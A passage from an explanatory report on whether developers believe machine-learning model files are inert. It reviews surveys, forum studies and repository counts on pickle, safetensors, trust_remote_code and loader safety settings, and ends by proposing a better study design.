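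Trusting the setting is also more reasonable than trusting the weights, because `safe_mode` is meant to block the code in a malicious Lambda layer. People should worry less when it is on. They are mistaken only if they think the protection is complete, since both settings have had flaws. Respondents' average comfort was 7.8 out of 10, which suggests that many still had some doubt.

Comfort rose less for PyTorch, perhaps because of how the survey described `weights_only`. Respondents read that with the setting on, they would have to supply the model's definition separately, possibly by importing shared code. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that people saw this as another risk. If so, they were right, because `weights_only` doesn't restrict that code. Some of the 13 who still worried may have understood the situation better than those who felt safe. The settings' names could also matter,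 since `weights_only` describes what the file may contain and, unlike `safe_mode`, doesn't mention safety.

The researchers also asked whether people's comfort with loading a model would change if it came from a hub that scans uploads, such as Hugging Face. Of the 53 respondents, 39 said they would be more comfortable. This could reflect trust in the hub's reputation as much as in its scanners, which passed some of the researchers' own exploits as safe.

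### What developers write about remote code

Online posts show what developers raise without a survey question prompting them. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub forums for `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo`, the options that let a library run a repository's Python files. The search returned more than 17,000 GitHub issues and proposed code changes, so the team kept only those with an option's name in the title. After removing posts that mentioned an option only in passing, they had 612 discussions, 519 of them from GitHub.

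Two researchers decided separately which posts were relevant, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The two researchers' agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each had kept half of the posts, that kappa would mean they disagreed about one post in four. Another team might therefore have chosen a noticeably different set of posts.

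The team sorted the discussions into six themes:

| Theme | What developers wrote about |
|---|---|
| Compatibility | Models that fail to load, and hosting services that refuse to run remote code |
| Avoiding remote code | Leaderboards that forbid the option, and ways to edit or copy a model's files so as not to need it |
| Official support | Requests to move a model's code into the main library |
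| Misconceptions | Wrong ideas about what the option does |
| Security and trust | Fear of malicious code, and doubts about which files run and whether anything isolates them |
| Usability and documentation | Unclear error messages, and confusion about where to put the option |

Siddiq and colleagues say that "many users" believe `trust_remote_code` only lets the library load metadata, despite the option's name. This is the most relevant misconception because it closely resembles the belief that weights are inert. These users expect to receive only a description for the library to read.

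Other developers confused the option with choosing a particular version of a repository. Some also assumed that the option works the same way for every model and library.

These posts can't show how common the misconceptions are among users in general. Developers who understand the option, or never need it, have little reason to write about it. Many of the posts also come from developers who understood the danger well enough to refuse remote code or ask what protects them from it.

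### Most conversion requests went unanswered

People's response to safetensors may also indicate what they believe. A Hugging Face tool copies a PyTorch model into the safetensors format and sends a request to add the new file to the model's repository. The owner can add the file by merging the request, or can close or ignore the request. Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 of these requests, sent to 35,094 repositories.

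| Outcome | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 13.9% | 6,100 |
| Left open | 83.5% | 36,400 |
| Neither, presumably closed without merging | 2.6% | 1,100 |

Owners therefore ignored most requests but seldom refused one. Casey and colleagues suggest that developers may not trust the format or the tool. But many owners may never have looked at the request, because anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, including one whose author stopped maintaining it years ago. The share of requests merged also rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Hugging Face staff had 93% of their requests merged.

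Only 27 requests had comments from at least two people, and these developers mainly wanted to know whether the converted file worked. Some reported files that crashed or gave worse results. One developer found that the new file behaved like the original model instead of their refined version. These are good reasons to hesitate to convert a model, even for someone who knows that loading a pickle file can run code.

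A few comments address the belief more directly. One developer questioned the point of safetensors, and Hugging Face's developers replied that people should understand "the seriousness of what pickle files enable an attacker to do". Another developer wrote that the advantage was faster loading more than "precaution", so people can adopt the safer format without caring about safety.

Casey and colleagues also followed 1,032 older repositories, created before safetensors came out in September 2022 and still active in 2024. About 9% of the 4,889 updates to their model files added a safetensors file, and 95.7% of those came from merging the tool's requests. Of the repositories that converted, 98.7% also kept the old PyTorch file. Keeping it helps people with older programs, but it also means they can still open a pickle file.

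In 418 forum posts and proposed code changes about safetensors, developers mostly discussed how to load the files, convert them and fix errors, though some compared the format's safety with pickle's. The two researchers who sorted these posts agreed much more closely than in the study of remote code, with a kappa of 0.88.

### How many models still use pickle?

Published figures on the move away from pickle differ widely. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in almost half of Hugging Face's popular repositories, while *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in fewer than one in ten. Both teams counted repositories with about 1,000 or more downloads a month, but they chose repositories of different ages.

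| Count | Repositories examined | Share with a pickle file |
|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues, March 2025 | 16,661 of any age | 44.9% (21% had only pickle models) |
| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | 10,023 created between July 2025 and June 2026 | 9.3% |

Both figures can be right, because publishers of new models have largely stopped using pickle, while older repositories remain popular and usually keep their old files. In the earlier study, repositories with pickle models had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, including more than 400 million from repositories with only pickle models. The 2.1 billion figure overstates how often people load a pickle file, because many of these repositories also offer a safetensors copy.

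The teams also identified pickles differently, but this explains little of the gap. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions. Qin and colleagues used Hugging Face's scan results and examined the files that had none, which removed only 580 of 10,125 suspected pickles.

Other statements about adoption are harder to use. In April 2026, Hugging Face called safetensors the default format on its hub, "used by tens of thousands of models". The hub had 2.7 million models that month, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a paper on software that reads pickles. Taken literally, the company's figure means that less than 4% of them used safetensors. That is probably far too low, since more than 9,000 of the popular new repositories in Qin and colleagues' count had no pickles, though some of these will use GGUF or another format. Siddiq and colleagues also describe safetensors adoption as low, which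 no longer seems true of popular new models.

A publisher can stop using pickle just because safetensors is the default, so a fall in pickle use doesn't prove that people have understood the danger.

### Developers rarely check a model in their code

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked at what developers do with models that a scanner has flagged. They searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 such models from Protect AI's public database. Open-source projects referred to 3,757 of them (22%) in more than 5,000 repositories.

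The team then analysed 1,156 non-test Python files to find recurring patterns in how programs use these models. None of these patterns included a step to verify where the model came from or make it safer to load. Developers often accepted the library's default settings or turned a protection off.

This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it sounds. A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious, and the project may load a safe copy from the same repository. Developers could also have checked the model before writing the code, and the code wouldn't show that. The default they accepted may also be protective, as PyTorch's has been since version 2.6.

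As with Whisper, the person loading the model sometimes doesn't choose the setting. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models and found that 219 (15%) contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject. Flair, a text-analysis library, turns off the restriction in its own code so that its models will load.

Nguyen and colleagues' findings are therefore better evidence of developers' habits than of their beliefs. A developer might write the same line of code because they think weights are inert, because they trust the publisher, or because they assume the library will protect them.

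### How to measure the belief directly

A better study would ask people what they think happens when a file loads. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues took a similar approach in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), studying how developers picture a machine-learning system and which parts they consider vulnerable. Developers often confused attacks specific to machine learning with ordinary security problems, and thought more about the security of whole workflows than of individual models. Questions about loading should therefore cover the library and the rest of the download as well as the weights.

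Such a study could work like this:

1. Show people a line of code that loads a model and ask them to describe, in their own words, what the computer does. At this stage, the researchers shouldn't mention security or offer a list of answers.
2. Ask whether opening each of several files could delete a folder, and how sure they are. The files should include a photograph, a safetensors file, a PyTorch checkpoint and a repository with Python code. Without some inert files, a person who distrusts everything would appear well informed. The question about the checkpoint must also give the PyTorch version and settings, because the right answer depends on them.
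3. Give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same script, one with `safe_mode=False`, one with a neutral name for the setting and one with no visible setting. If people worry much more about the first version, the name is causing some of the worry.
4. Say that the file comes from a stranger in some cases and from a well-known company in others. Then ask separately whether the file could run code and whether the person would open it. This would separate people who trust the company from people who hold the belief.

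The researchers should sample at random from a defined group, such as developers who recently published code that loads a model. About 385 responses would give a margin of error of five percentage points, though a low response rate could still bias the result. Repeating the study every year or two would show whether people are moving from trusting weights to trusting settings.
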